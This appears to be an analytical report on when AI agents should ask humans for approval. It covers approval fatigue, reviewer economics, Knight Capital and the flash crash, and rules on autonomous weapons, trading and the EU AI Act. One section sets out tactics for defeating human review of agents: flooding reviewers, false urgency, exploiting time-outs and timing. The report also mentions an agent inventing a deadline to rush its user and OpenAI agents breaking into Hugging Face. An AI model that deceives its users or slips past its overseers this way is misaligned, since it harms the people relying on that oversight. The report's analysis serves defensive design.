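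*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 systems that ask for approval during a task and found that most ask about single commands or calls. A few, such as the coding agent Devin, ask about a plan. One decision about a plan can replace dozens of later ones, and it comes before the work starts, when a rival may not have started acting.

A single command can be hard to judge even for someone paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, approving a routine-looking setup script permits whatever code the script contains.

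A reviewer who approves an agent's actions one at a time can miss the harm they do together. An agent might leak a customer list by reading it, compressing it and copying it to a folder that outsiders can open, though each step looks harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues against one-at-a-time approval for this reason, and proposes showing the reviewer the combined consequence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should also show whether the user could reverse the action. It warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a company shouldn't read it as growing trust in the agent.

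Participants did much better than Anthropic's testers in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an independently funded study that took 113 people from outside the software industry through a simulated day. Those who decided on every action blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94% of those it required. But the requests described each action in plain language, and seven of the 18 went too far, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice a single dangerous command in a whole session.

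Asking less often did not help by itself. When a model chose which actions to refer to participants, they approved 46% of the seven actions that went too far, compared with 40% when they saw every action. Both groups had short sessions, so asking less often could still help by reducing fatigue over a working day. Not every approval was a mistake. In the group that saw every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

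### Watching instead of approving

Many experienced users stop approving actions and watch the agent instead, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. In Anthropic's February 2026 data on Claude Code, which still asked for approval by default at the time, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones.

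Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, only differently. That is plausible, but these users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. Software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test it before release.

Users interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%. Much of what users added was therefore information the agent didn't have, rather than a second opinion on the same facts.

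Watching causes no delay when the agent is right, but it doesn't help with a harmful action that nobody can undo. Anthropic's model classified only 0.8% of agents' actions through the company's public interface as irreversible. The share is probably higher in contests, since a firm can't usually take back a completed trade or a winning bid.

Anthropic uses these data to argue against laws that would require a human to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the results from its 1,053 testers suggest that such a law would produce many careless approvals.

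### Why vigilance gets more expensive

A careful reviewer finds errors less often as an agent improves. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon study how this affects the cost of employing reviewers. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, keeping people checking consistently requires sharply higher pay as AI errors become rarer.

The rarer an AI's errors are, the larger the bonus needed to make a human reviewer check its work. As a simplified example, suppose a proper check takes $1 worth of effort. The employer can see whether an error got through, but not whether the reviewer checked, so it pays a bonus for every case in which no error gets through. A reviewer who skips the check loses the bonus only if the AI was wrong. If the AI errs in one case in ten, the bonus must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If it errs in one case in a thousand,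 the bonus must be at least $1,000.

No employer would pay that for routine work. Bastani and Cachon expect some employers to delay adopting better AI, some to drop the human and accept occasional failures, and some to prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. Passi and Singh similarly warn, based on fieldwork, that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people grow complacent.

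Employers could also plant errors. If one case in 50 contained a planted error, the bonus in the example would drop from $1,000 to about $48. However, each planted case takes a reviewer's time and may delay real requests.

The Wharton summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so people know where to look. It also advises asking people to decide when to trust the AI, rather than to check everything.

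### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its order software. The fullest official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight had begun installing new code on eight servers on 27 July. A technician missed one server, which kept old code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached that server, and the old code kept sending orders to the market without counting the shares it had already traded. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

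There were four chances to prevent or limit the loss:

| Stage | Time available | What Knight lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the code | Days | A second technician to check all eight servers |
| Error emails before the market opened | 89 minutes | Someone whose job was to act on them |
| First unwanted orders | About a second | A limit that stopped orders automatically |
| Trading under way | 45 minutes | Clear guidance on when to disconnect |

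The SEC found that a simple human double-check could have revealed the server that Knight Capital missed in its 2012 software update, and averted the trading failure that followed. From 8:01 a.m. on the day of the failure, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails that named the order software and an error in it. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. A single request that someone had to answer would have been a better safeguard.

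Once trading began, Knight needed an automatic limit. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions built up at an even rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions. At that rate, stopping at $2 million would have cost it around $140,000, and even a $200 million limit would have kept the loss near $14 million. If a reviewer had taken ten minutes to approve a shutdown while orders kept going out, Knight would have lost about $100 million in that time.

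Human monitoring didn't help much. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits and fell behind as volume rose. The technology team tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old code there too.

An automatic limit could not have found the missing code, so people would still have had to diagnose the fault before Knight started trading again.

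Some of Knight's human checks had failed without any time pressure. In the annual certificate for March 2012, its chief executive was supposed to certify that Knight's trading controls complied with the SEC's rule. He mistakenly signed a certificate that Knight only had processes for complying, and didn't notice the error. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error.

### Five seconds in the flash crash

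On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC (the futures regulator) investigated, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

At 2:32 p.m., with the market already falling, a large fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to make up 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or speed. Other traders passed contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised volume, so the program sold faster.

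The price fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41, then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME Group, which owns the exchange, said that the price fell the last 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software automatically halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

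CME Group (2010) credits the halt with leading to the recovery. CME was defending its own safeguard, and we can't know whether prices would have recovered without the halt. But the timing is striking, and the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery didn't depend on the program stopping. The regulators' staff also concluded that a halt can give traders time to reassess and programs time to reset.

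During those five seconds, buyers could place orders without anyone trading ahead of them, but no one reviewed or approved anything.

The pauses in individual shares were different. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that traders and risk managers could decide whether to continue. They had sensible questions, such as whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would later cancel their trades. But many firms paused at once while the market stayed open, and as they withdrew, sellers could not find enough buyers. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges and the industry regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

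Pausing may have been the right choice for each firm. The review also worked eventually, since buyers and sellers returned once people had checked their data, and most prices were normal again by about 3 p.m. The damage came from the period when some firms had paused while others kept trading. The exchange's halt had avoided this in the E-Mini by stopping everyone together.

A human check could have done the most good before 2:32. The same fund had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using some manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. Ten minutes spent questioning the new settings would have been a small delay compared with a sale of that length. The value of such a review is easier to see in hindsight, and the reviewer would have had to understand how the program behaved in a nervous market. The best result would have been a price limit in the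 program, which could have slowed the selling without anyone watching.

### Which decisions gain from human judgement?

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested ways to divide decisions between people and an AI in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and sent uncertain cases to people, along with the AI's prediction. People put in less effort when the AI looked confident, so asking them to confirm its surest answers would have added little. People also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information.

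The same division suits many agents if their confidence is justified. A confident agent can still be wrong, so potential damage matters as well as doubt. A company may reasonably want a human to confirm before an agent deletes the company's main database, even if the agent is 99.9% sure.

Human judgement adds most when the reviewer can find out something the agent can't. The security analyst can ring the accountant and ask whether she is abroad. The fund's managers know whether they need to sell today or could take all week. Reviewers can also judge whether a plan serves its purpose or whether code is ready for eight servers, if the request includes enough information and they have enough time.

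Asking a human adds little except delay when the request is one of dozens of routine commands in an afternoon, or when the reviewer sees only what an automated check has already seen. It is also the wrong way to enforce a numerical limit. Knight's managers had already set a $2 million limit for that account, so a program could have stopped the orders without asking them again. People who understood the fault would still have had to decide when it was safe to resume, but with the orders stopped, they could have taken an hour to decide without sending another unwanted one.

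## Can a rival exploit the pause on purpose?

A rival that knows when an agent asks a human, and how long the answer takes, can plan its actions around the pause. The first four tactics in the table exploit the pause, and the last makes the agent act without asking.

| Tactic | Example | What the rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Act when reviewers are away | Log in at 2 a.m. on a public holiday | A longer wait |
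| Overload the reviewer | Set off dozens of false alarms first | A longer wait or a careless answer |
| Provoke a needless pause | Spread a rumour that makes the agent doubt a good offer | Time to take the offer first |
| Count on the default action | Do nothing that would hurry the reviewer until the time-out passes | Whatever the agent does after silence |
| Claim false urgency | Say that another buyer is about to sign | A decision that no human checks |

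A rival can profit from an agent that asks a human too often or too rarely. Another buyer for the machine the factory wants would like the agent to wait for the engineer. A seller whose machine doesn't fit the production line would like the agent to buy before the engineer has seen the drawings.

### Attacks outside office hours

Ransomware encrypts a company's files until it pays, and criminals usually launch it when the office is closed. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 incidents that the security company's teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Most of the victims had fewer than 1,000 employees. In these incidents, 88% of ransomware deployments and 79% of data thefts happened outside the victims' local business hours.

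Those percentages are less dramatic than they sound, because attacks made at random times would fall outside business hours about 70% of the time. Sophos counts business hours as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday. Per hour, ransomware was still about three times as likely outside business hours as during them, and data theft about one and a half times as likely. Of 321 attacks since January 2023 with a known starting time, 37% began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., more than twice the share expected if attacks were spread evenly through the day.

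Sophos found that ransomware deployments were spread almost evenly over the week, with slightly more on Thursdays and Fridays. In Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025), by contrast, 52% of the organisations that reported an attack said it came on a weekend or holiday, although weekends and ten public holidays make up only 31% of the year. The share ranged from 41% in Canada to 59% in Singapore. The survey had 1,500 respondents, according to IAPP's *It's the most wonderful time of the year for threat actors*. It relied on their memories, so Sophos's case records are better evidence of timing. Both companies sell security products, so both benefit from alarming figures.

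Attackers who strike on weekends and holidays meet a weaker defence. Semperis found that 78% of organisations with a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks, cut its staff by at least half at those times. In the same survey, 6% left it unstaffed. ITPro's *Out-of-hours ransomware attacks have a greater impact on revenue* reports an older survey of organisations attacked on a weekend or holiday, in which 60% took longer to work out how far the attack had spread and half responded more slowly overall.

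Attackers also have time to choose when to strike. ITPro's *Ransomware attacks most likely to strike after-hours* describes dozens of investigations from 2017 to 2019, in which attackers normally waited at least three days after the first sign of an intrusion before deploying the ransomware. The investigators said only that some attackers "possibly" chose to strike after hours intentionally. In Sophos's newer cases, intruders typically tried to reach the server that controls logins 3.4 hours into the attack, but stole data about 79 hours in.

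Attackers could produce the same pattern simply by keeping their own working hours, since morning in Moscow is the middle of the night in California. Paganini (2026), in *Ransomware Operators Keep Business Hours. The Data Proves It*, reports on 16,699 posts in which 200 ransomware groups named their victims. Half appeared between 15:00 and 22:59 UTC, and Sunday had less than 40% as many as Monday. But the posts show when groups publicise attacks, not when the break-ins happen, and the people who run a ransomware brand often don't carry out the break-ins themselves. If attackers did work those hours, they would hit New York between late morning and early evening, which doesn't fit a peak around midnight.

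Daytime attacks may also be undercounted because staff notice them before the ransomware runs. The timing of some attacks is accidental, as it apparently was in the weekend break-in at Hugging Face.

The security company Arctic Wolf provides a weaker statistic. ITPro's *Cyber professionals are losing sleep over late night attacks* reports that 51% of the company's alerts came after hours and about 15% at weekends, and presents this as deliberate timing. But weekends make up 29% of the week, so alerts were only about half as common then as an even spread would predict. Employees' harmless activity triggers many alerts, which probably explains the lower weekend rate.

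The Sophos data make it likely that many ransomware criminals prefer to attack when fewer people are watching. They don't show that anyone is exploiting an approval step, because an empty office would help an attacker even if the defenders never needed approval.

### Overloading the reviewer

Suppose the factory's engineer reviews requests from several agents. Each takes her five minutes on average, so she can handle 12 an hour, and she receives 6. She is free half the time, but requests sometimes arrive close together and have to queue. If they arrive at random and vary in difficulty, a standard formula gives her average response time, including the queue:

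average response time = 60 / (12 − requests per hour) minutes

When the human receives 6 requests an hour, her average response time is 10 minutes. If a rival adds 5 false requests an hour, her average response time rises to 60 minutes, even though her workload less than doubles.

The table shows how this changes the earlier race for the machine, against a rival who takes 30 minutes on average. Values are in thousands of dollars, and buying at once is worth 70.

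| False requests per hour | Average response time | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes | 75 |
| 1 | 12 minutes | 71 |
| 2 | 15 minutes | 67 |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 60 |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 50 |
| 5 | 60 minutes | 33 |

In this race, asking is better than buying at once only if the engineer's average response time is below about 13 minutes, and two false requests an hour are enough to raise it above that. At six an hour, she can no longer keep up, and the queue tends to grow for as long as the false requests continue.

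Who benefits depends on whether the agent notices that the queue has grown to 60 minutes. If it does, it buys at once, and the factory loses only $5,000 on average compared with a normal day. The second buyer gains nothing, because the agent always buys first, but the seller of an unsuitable machine gains, because nobody checks the drawings. If the agent still assumes that the engineer needs ten minutes, it keeps asking, and the factory loses $42,000 on average. The second buyer then beats the agent to the machine two times out of three, up from one in four.

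The 60-minute figure is a long-run average, and a steady flow of false requests would take a day or more to produce it. A burst works faster. The forty false alarms in the login example would keep a reviewer who works at this speed busy for 3 hours and 20 minutes. A rival can also overload a reviewer more easily when review capacity is low. If a night reviewer can handle 6 requests an hour and receives 3, the average response time is 20 minutes, and adding two false requests an hour raises it to 60 minutes.

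These calculations assume that the reviewer takes the same care however long the queue is. A real reviewer may hurry as the queue grows, and the answers would then still arrive on time but be worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for limiting reviewers' load, similarly describes overload as an invisible collapse in review quality. The best measurement so far comes from Anthropic's coding study, where testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions, although nobody was flooding them on purpose.

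Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a deliberate flood by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. The malicious action got through sooner when the agent asked a reviewer about nearly everything than when it asked only about riskier actions. Asking selectively only delayed the failure, because a large enough flood still overwhelmed the reviewer. Turan programmed the simulated reviewer to tire, so the result follows from that assumption and needs to be tested with real people.

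Security teams are often overloaded even when no rival is trying to overload them. Badlani (2026), in *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, cites a survey of 1,450 practitioners by the security company Vectra AI, which found an average of 2,992 alerts a day, 63% of which nobody dealt with. Most alerts aren't requests for approval, but the same people often handle both. An intruder who triggers an alert doesn't need to add others to a queue that is already this long.

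Turan treats flooding as an established tactic against security teams. The evidence for its use against the reviewers of AI agents comes from threat models and prototypes. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a system that protects the keys an agent uses to sign transactions and other data. In one test, the system blocked all 60 simple attacks without sending the operator any requests. An attacker who adapts to its filter can still trigger requests to the operator, and the prototype does not limit their number.

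Flooding can backfire on the rival because it attracts attention. Sophos expects AI to help unskilled attackers make more noise, and sees this as an opportunity for defenders. A competent analyst who received forty alarms in ten minutes would know something was wrong, even if she couldn't tell which alarm mattered. A few believable requests an hour would be harder to spot.

### Needless pauses and false urgency

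A rival can gain an advantage by causing a single well-timed pause. Suppose the agent already has permission to buy any machine that meets a list of conditions, and this machine meets them. The second buyer spreads a rumour that the machine is stolen, so the agent stops to ask the engineer, who takes 10 minutes on average to dismiss the rumour. If the second buyer needs 30 minutes on average to buy the machine, it now has a one-in-four chance of getting a machine it would otherwise have lost.

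Research on *learning to defer* suggests that such manipulation is possible. In this approach, a system learns to choose which of several experts, human or machine, should handle each case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks, designed by researchers rather than seen in real incidents, that alter the input so that a case goes to a less accurate expert or to an accomplice who earns money for each case. A rival might therefore influence who answers as well as whether the agent asks.

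In markets, the trigger for a pause can be public, like the sharp price moves that stopped many firms' trading systems in the flash crash. A trader who could cause such a move could, in principle, also cause the pause.

False urgency works by making the agent underestimate how much time it has. Suppose nobody else wants the machine, so asking the engineer is worth the full $100,000, but the seller tells the agent that another buyer is about to sign. If the agent concludes that it has ten minutes on average, and the engineer also needs ten, asking seems worth only $50,000. The agent instead buys at once, which is worth $70,000, so the lie costs the factory $30,000 on average. A seller who knows that the machine doesn't fit can use the same lie to complete a sale that the engineer would have stopped, and the factory loses $150,000.

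Fraudsters have long used invented deadlines on people, but the evidence that rivals use them on AI agents is still mostly theoretical. In the negotiation experiments by Pan and colleagues, an agent invented a two-minute deadline, but it did so to rush its own user. An agent that believes a rival's invented deadline makes the same mistake as one that overestimates the rival's speed, except that the rival causes this mistake on purpose.

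### Counting on silence

A rival can also exploit a time-out. In the login example, the account stays open if the analyst doesn't answer within 15 minutes, so a thief who knows this only needs the analyst to be late. If the analyst works at the same speed as the engineer and has the same queue, 22% of requests get no answer in that time. Five false requests an hour raise that share to 78%.

Locking the account by default would instead help a rival who wants employees locked out, so the company has to judge which outcome would do more harm.

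Rules for handling a flood of requests can create the same problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a flood should narrow what the agent may do or require a second person's approval. Either response could limit the damage from careless reviews, but a rival that knew the rule could start a flood to restrict the agent or lengthen the wait.

There is good evidence from auctions that people adapt their timing to a known rule. In the experiment by Ariely and colleagues, changing only the closing rule made late bidding common or rare.

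Nobody has run a comparable test with ransomware, for example by adding night staff at some companies and checking whether attackers move to other hours. Semperis found that weekend staffing was slightly better than a year earlier, and that there were fewer attacks on weekends and holidays. This is consistent with attackers avoiding well-staffed periods, but ransomware attacks had also become less frequent overall.

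### What does the rival need to know?

To exploit a pause reliably, a rival needs to know when the agent asks a human, how long answers take at different times, and what the agent does if nobody replies. Some of this is easy to find out. Office hours and public holidays are widely known, and companies announce many of the events that distract their staff. In Semperis's survey, 60% of ransomware attacks followed an event such as a merger or layoffs, though many companies that escaped attack probably went through one too. A rival can also trigger a harmless request and see how long the agent takes to act.

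The procedure itself may be harder to discover, unless the rival is already inside the network. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), a theoretical study of how attackers might target the people who supervise AI systems, lists decision procedures as information a company should keep confidential. It also considers bribery, coercion and stolen logins, any of which could reveal the procedure or let the attacker answer in the reviewer's place.

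One of Sophos's cases shows how an attacker can benefit from knowing when people expect a request. Employees typed their passwords into a fake login page. Within seconds, the attacker used the passwords to log in to the real system, which asked the employees to confirm the login. They approved the request because they were expecting it. The company was slow to reset the stolen passwords, and the attacker was still active nearly a week later, with no need for a new approval because the first one was still valid. No AI agent was involved, but an agent's reviewer could make the same mistake with a request that arrived at the expected moment.

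Predictable delays can matter more than the average delay. Suppose one company's analysts always answer in 10 minutes. Another's answer in 5 minutes for most of the day but in 35 minutes between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., which also averages 10 minutes. An intruder needs 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine, which is less than the second company's overnight delay.

| Intruder's timing | Always 10 minutes | 5 minutes by day, 35 at night |
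|---|---|---|
| Strikes at a random hour | 29% | 25% |
| Knows the slow hours and strikes then | 29% | 70% |

The percentages are the intruder's chance of reaching the second machine before the analysts answer. The second company is slightly safer against intruders who strike at random, but much worse off against one who knows its schedule. If its four slow hours fell at a different time each day and the intruder couldn't tell when, the intruder's chance would drop from 70% back to 25%, even though the analysts would be no faster on average.

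## When do rules let an agent act without asking?

Companies usually write their own escalation procedures, but in some fields governments have decided which actions need a human's approval. Most of their rules let a machine act alone within limits that people set beforehand. The rules differ in how tight those limits are and whether anyone checks the results.

### Weapons that defend ships and bases

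The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense's 2023 edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon fires without waiting for human approval, but its design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

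That phrase has no agreed definition and doesn't require constant control, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out. In 2016, American diplomats at the United Nations said it was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target, and leave individual shots to the machine. Allies use other phrases. Australia's coalition partners have three formulations among them, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site.

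The directive's main pause for human approval comes long before a battle. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before troops use them.

Supervised systems that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles from "time-critical or saturation attacks" don't need this senior review if they attack only equipment, such as missiles and drones. A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defenders can handle one by one. Suppose 20 drones will reach a ship in a minute, and an operator needs six seconds to approve each shot. The operator can approve only ten shots, so at least ten drones get through. If the system fires by itself, the operator can spend that minute watching for mistakes, such as targeting a friendly aircraft.

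The exemption covers only the senior review. The directive still requires human judgement, testing and ordinary approval of the weapon, and an operator must be able to stop the system before it does unacceptable damage. As with any veto window, being able to stop the system helps only if the operator notices a mistake in time, and the directive sets no minimum time for noticing.

The situation can also change after a human has approved a weapon's use. The directive requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Just Security describes a harder case. A commander sends drones against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original approval lets the drones hunt for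 the tanks one at a time, even inside the approved area.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, would keep autonomous weapons out of close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians, but thinks they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. In 2009, Ramos authorised fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The story is good evidence that close combat is confusing, but weaker evidence that humans judge it better than machines. Ramos accepts that software might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the evidence.

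### Waivers and changes in 2026

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgency or require an end date for the waiver. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report waivers to it, under Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act (enactment recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, each report must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the Pentagon expects it to last.

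In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That put the deadline for the update in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The wording above comes from the 2023 edition, and a replacement could change the exemptions.

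The memorandum aims to speed up military use of AI, but it also requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition without the human approving its actions beforehand.

A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's draft would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That extension could matter more than another rule about firing, because if an AI system draws up the target list, a human who approves each strike may be relying on a choice of targets that nobody examined.

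### Trading limits instead of approvals

American and European trading rules don't require a human to approve individual orders. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their systems must automatically reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. Staff must receive reports immediately after trades, and the broker must review its controls every year.

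The SEC brought its first case under this rule against Knight Capital, where a working automatic limit would have prevented most of the loss.

The EU's RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018, goes into more detail about what people must do:

- Someone whom senior management has chosen must authorise an algorithm before the firm uses it or changes it substantially.
- The firm's systems must limit the price, value and volume of orders, and the number of messages an algorithm sends.
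- After a set number of repeated trades, the system must switch the algorithm off until a designated staff member turns it back on.
- Staff must monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.
- The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately.

These rules place the pause where delay does the least harm. A human authorises the algorithm before it starts trading, and again after it has stopped. If the firm wants to send an order that its limits have blocked, the risk-management team must check the order and a designated person must authorise it. RTS 6 allows this only temporarily, for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances. A rival may trade first while they decide, but an order large or unusual enough to be blocked is one of the few worth delaying.

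Neither rule requires approval of ordinary orders, so neither needs an exception for urgent ones. Urgency matters mainly when something goes wrong, because the firm must then be able to stop quickly.

### The EU AI Act's two-person check

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must be designed so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them safely. The oversight required depends on a system's risk, its autonomy and how people use it. For most high-risk systems, it can be enough to have a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in but doesn't approve each action.

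The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from security cameras to a list of names. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If each checker independently confirmed one in five false matches, both would confirm only one in 25. The benefit would be smaller if both made the same mistake because the photograph was blurred.

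The second check does not have to double the delay. Suppose each person takes ten minutes on average, with the same kind of variation as the engineer in the factory example. Together they need an average of 20 minutes if one starts when the other finishes, but only 15 if they work at the same time.

The two-person check doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception can apply even when there is plenty of time for the check, and it covers fields in which a wrong match may lead to an arrest or a deportation.

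Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The two-person check is therefore not yet compulsory in December 2026.

Article 5, in force since February 2025, does make an exception for urgency. It bans the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, except for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child or preventing an imminent threat to life. For those purposes, they normally need permission first from a judge or an independent authority. In an urgent case they can start without it, but must request it within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

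Here the police can act while they wait for the judge's review. The deletion requirement gives that later review some force, but it can't undo an arrest. Article 5 therefore also bars anyone from taking a decision with harmful legal effects based solely on the system's output.

### What developers tell their agents

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution and published a new version of it in January 2026. The constitution acknowledges that waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It encourages Claude to look for ways to ask a question while continuing to work, or to make choices that people can easily see and reverse. It says Claude should be most careful just before a destructive action, when human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

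The constitution also tells Claude to be sceptical of claims of urgency. If another agent relays an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat this as a report that someone approved the action, and check it before doing anything consequential. Such scepticism could help against a seller who invents a rival buyer, but Claude would still need a way to check whether the buyer exists.

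The September 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on limits agreed beforehand. A person and an agent agree on the intermediate goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the resources it may use. This scope must also include a "shutdown timer", a limit on time or some other resource after which the agent stops unless a human renews its permission. The agent should ask when a wrong assumption would cause serious problems, and otherwise make reasonable assumptions and state them.

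Both documents favour caution about irreversible actions, but it isn't always clear which option is cautious. In the login example, the agent can easily unlock the account again, but it can't undo a missed deadline or a theft. The agent has to compare the harm from acting with the harm from waiting, and neither document includes a formula for this.

These instructions also don't guarantee that an agent will behave as intended. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face despite the company's written principles. Companies therefore need technical limits on what an agent can do, as well as instructions about when to ask.

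### Automated responses in cyber defence

The weapons directive excludes cyber capabilities, and the EU AI Act doesn't treat software used only for cybersecurity as a safety component of critical infrastructure. A company deciding whether its agent may isolate a laptop therefore has to rely mostly on guidance and its own judgement.

The US standards agency NIST has long accepted automated responses. Under one control in its security catalogue, SP 800-53, a system notifies named staff of a suspicious event and takes the least disruptive action that will end it, choosing from actions the organisation set beforehand. Another control shuts down a whole system automatically after certain violations, but NIST advises organisations to consider whether this would conflict with keeping essential services running. This matches the earlier calculation about the laptop and the order server.

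NIST wrote these controls for automation in general, and newer guidance covers AI agents specifically. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand recommend starting with low-risk tasks and keeping human approval for high-impact actions. They put reversibility and limiting damage ahead of efficiency. For industrial equipment, where a mistake can injure people, joint guidance from December 2025 advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

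A company also has authority only over its own network. American law bars it from breaking into an attacker's computer, however urgent the attack. An agent may be free to disconnect a stolen laptop from the company's network, but not to delete stolen files from the thief's computer.

### Which conditions recur?

The table shows when each rule lets a machine, or the people using it, act without the usual approval. "Reversible" means the rule requires or favours actions that people can undo.

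| Rule | Little time | Limited scope | Reversible | Prior approval | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: defence of crewed sites and vehicles | Yes | Yes | No | Of the weapon | Monitoring |
| Directive 3000.09: urgent waiver | Yes | Not specified | No | From the deputy secretary | Report to Congress |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | No | Yes | No | Of the limits | Trade reports, annual review |
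| RTS 6 | No | Yes | No | Of the algorithm and limits | Alerts, annual review |
| EU AI Act: urgent police use | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Request within 24 hours |
| EU AI Act: exception to two-person check | No | Yes | No | By law | Not specified |
| Anthropic's constitution | Considered | Yes | Yes | Of the task | Not specified |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No | Yes | Yes | Of the scope | Not specified |
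| NIST's automated responses | No | Yes | Partly | Of the actions | Staff notified |

Limited scope is the most common condition, while only three of the nine rows list lack of time as a formal requirement. Trading firms don't have to prove that each order is urgent, because the limits apply all the time. Weapons and trading rules don't require actions to be reversible, since people can rarely undo a shot or a completed trade. These rules instead restrict what the machine may do.

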